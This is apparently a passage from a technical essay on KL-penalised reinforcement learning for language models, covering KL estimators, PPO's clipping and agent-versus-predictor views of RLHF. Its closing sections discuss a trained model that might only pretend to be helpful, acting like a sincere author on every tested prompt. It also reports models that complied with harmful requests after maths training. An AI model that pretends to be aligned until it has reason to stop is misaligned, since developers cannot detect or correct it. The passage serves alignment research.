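The runs that started from the offline model also used it as the reference for KL, so they had a different target. The fairest comparison is between offline and online training that both started from the supervised model. Online training did better by about six points at both sizes.

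Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rules. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at selecting summaries as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the training set with more prompts made almost no difference, which counts against one of the other explanations they considered, that additional samples simply make the optimisation easier.

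If this idea is right, online training should lose its advantage over offline training when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the advantage was at most about one point. It vanished when summaries were scored by their overlap with a human-written reference, a score that a judge can compute only by knowing the reference.

I don't consider the explanation settled, because pairing the best and worst of 25 samples gives a sharper contrast than an ordinary human comparison, and this may have helped the online runs. The two-word experiment used a similar procedure and showed little gain, which counts against this alternative, but two words also leave little room for improvement. The theory also predicts that the gap should close with enough data, but the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes tested.

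### The penalty in the code

The equivalence proof also assumes that training follows the gradient of the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, checked whether common implementations of the KL penalty produce that gradient.

Developers estimate KL(π‖π0) from samples. The simplest estimate is log(π/π0). A popular alternative, called K3, is

π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π)

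The log-ratio and K3 have the same average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. For the tilted distribution in the four-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratio is −0.74 for A and 1.26 for D, while K3 is 0.35 for A and 0.54 for D. Both average 0.20 over all the answers.

An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Developers either subtract it from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates. When the software differentiates the loss, it treats the samples as fixed and ignores the effect of the policy on which samples appear. The four combinations behave very differently:

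| Estimate | Position | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | No penalty, only noise | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Reward | A biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | A penalty on KL(π0‖π) at each token | Stable |

Popular implementations of GRPO put K3 in the loss, so they penalise KL in the opposite direction from the proof. In the four-answer example, if each answer is a single token and β = 1, the optimum gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.23, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.37, compared with 0.24, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.18 for the tilted distribution. D is about twice as likely, although the reward and β are the same.

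With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum under this penalty also approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks, but much more slowly than the tilted distribution does. At β = 0.1, the optimum is correct 95.2% of the time, compared with 99.995% for the tilted distribution.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. They compared putting the log-ratio in the reward with putting K3, an estimate of the KL divergence, in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave relative gains of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Both stable versions did better with a smaller β.

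Many developers drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable. This often works with fresh samples, and the forgetting experiments show that an unpenalised run can stay fairly close to the base model. But when Shah and colleagues trained on samples from much older versions of the policy, some runs without a penalty became unstable, while both stable versions of the penalty kept training steady. They note that regularly resetting the reference policy can also keep training steady, without a fixed base model.

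Jacob Hilton points out that a well-tuned algorithm can limit how much the policy changes without a penalty. This applies to PPO, which restricts how far each update moves the policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that this limit, or stopping at a chosen KL, may be a good enough substitute in practice, though it acknowledges that the convergence proof covers neither. It also notes that runs with an explicit penalty earned more proxy reward at the same KL than runs without one, so the two must have learned somewhat different policies.

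PPO's limit is measured from the previous policy, not from the base model. A common setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. After 38 rounds of 20% increases, the token would be about a thousand times as likely as at the start. The limit therefore slows the policy's movement away from the base model, but the total change depends on when the developer stops training.

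### Agents and predictors

Charlie Steiner argued that reinforcement learning and conditioning produce different kinds of system. Steiner used "conditioning" to mean attaching human ratings to texts, training a model to predict the texts, and prompting it with a high rating. This model learns to predict many kinds of author. Steiner saw RLHF as training an agent that acts in an environment made of text and steers that environment towards preferred outcomes. Steiner expected conditioning to preserve more variety, and thought it safer to ask for a rating that people regularly achieve than to seek the highest possible one. The drawbacks were a harder learning problem and probably worse performance.

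A commenter answered by citing OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its developers had trained it to imitate highly rated samples, but it still collapsed onto a few outputs, so clearly that people wrongly blamed RLHF. Steiner replied that training on rated samples of the model's own output might amount to a reinforcement-learning step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also treats such training and reinforcement learning as essentially the same. The commenter suspected that excessive fine-tuning had caused the collapse instead.

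The example is a good reason not to blame collapse on reinforcement learning alone. But it doesn't test Steiner's proposal, because it involves imitating only the best samples, while Steiner proposed training on all samples with their ratings. Steiner had not seen anyone check rating-conditioned models for collapse, and Luo and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure variety.

The commenter also questioned the word "agent", since both methods produce a policy that assigns probabilities to the next token. Steiner replied by locating the agent in the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the base probabilities, as if it were spending a limited KL budget. At the KL-penalised optimum, that factor is exp(r/β)/Z, which is also the factor in the Bayesian update. An agent spending its budget and a predictor conditioned on evidence are then two descriptions of the same probabilities, so we cannot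 tell which description is better by measuring outputs on the training prompts.

Even if the trained model is a predictor, we may not know what it has conditioned on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model rewarded for helpfulness, which might learn to continue text as a very helpful AI would, or as an AI pretending to be helpful would. Either could earn a high reward. Similarly, if people reward beautiful images, the model might learn what is beautiful, or what one rater likes.

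Suppose the base model assigns a sincere author three times the probability of a pretender, and both would pass every training test. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success leaves the odds at three to one, even after a thousand more successes of the same kind. Copying, feedback labels and reinforcement learning all have this problem, because the evidence doesn't distinguish the sincere author from the pretender. A trained network may not even preserve the three-to-one odds, because many different networks fit the same training answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests basing the reward on the log of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has a specific property. This makes the intended condition explicit, although the model may still learn a different condition that fits the training data.

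New prompts can separate some of the possibilities. For example, changing the value of a jack distinguishes a model that reads the rule from one that has memorised it. Tests can also reveal unintended changes. After Ren and colleagues trained models on correct mathematics solutions, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. But the sincere author and the pretender differ only on prompts that give the pretender a reason to stop pretending, and a developer may not know which prompts those are. If their outputs agree on every prompt that anyone tries, evidence about the model's aims has to come from its internal workings.
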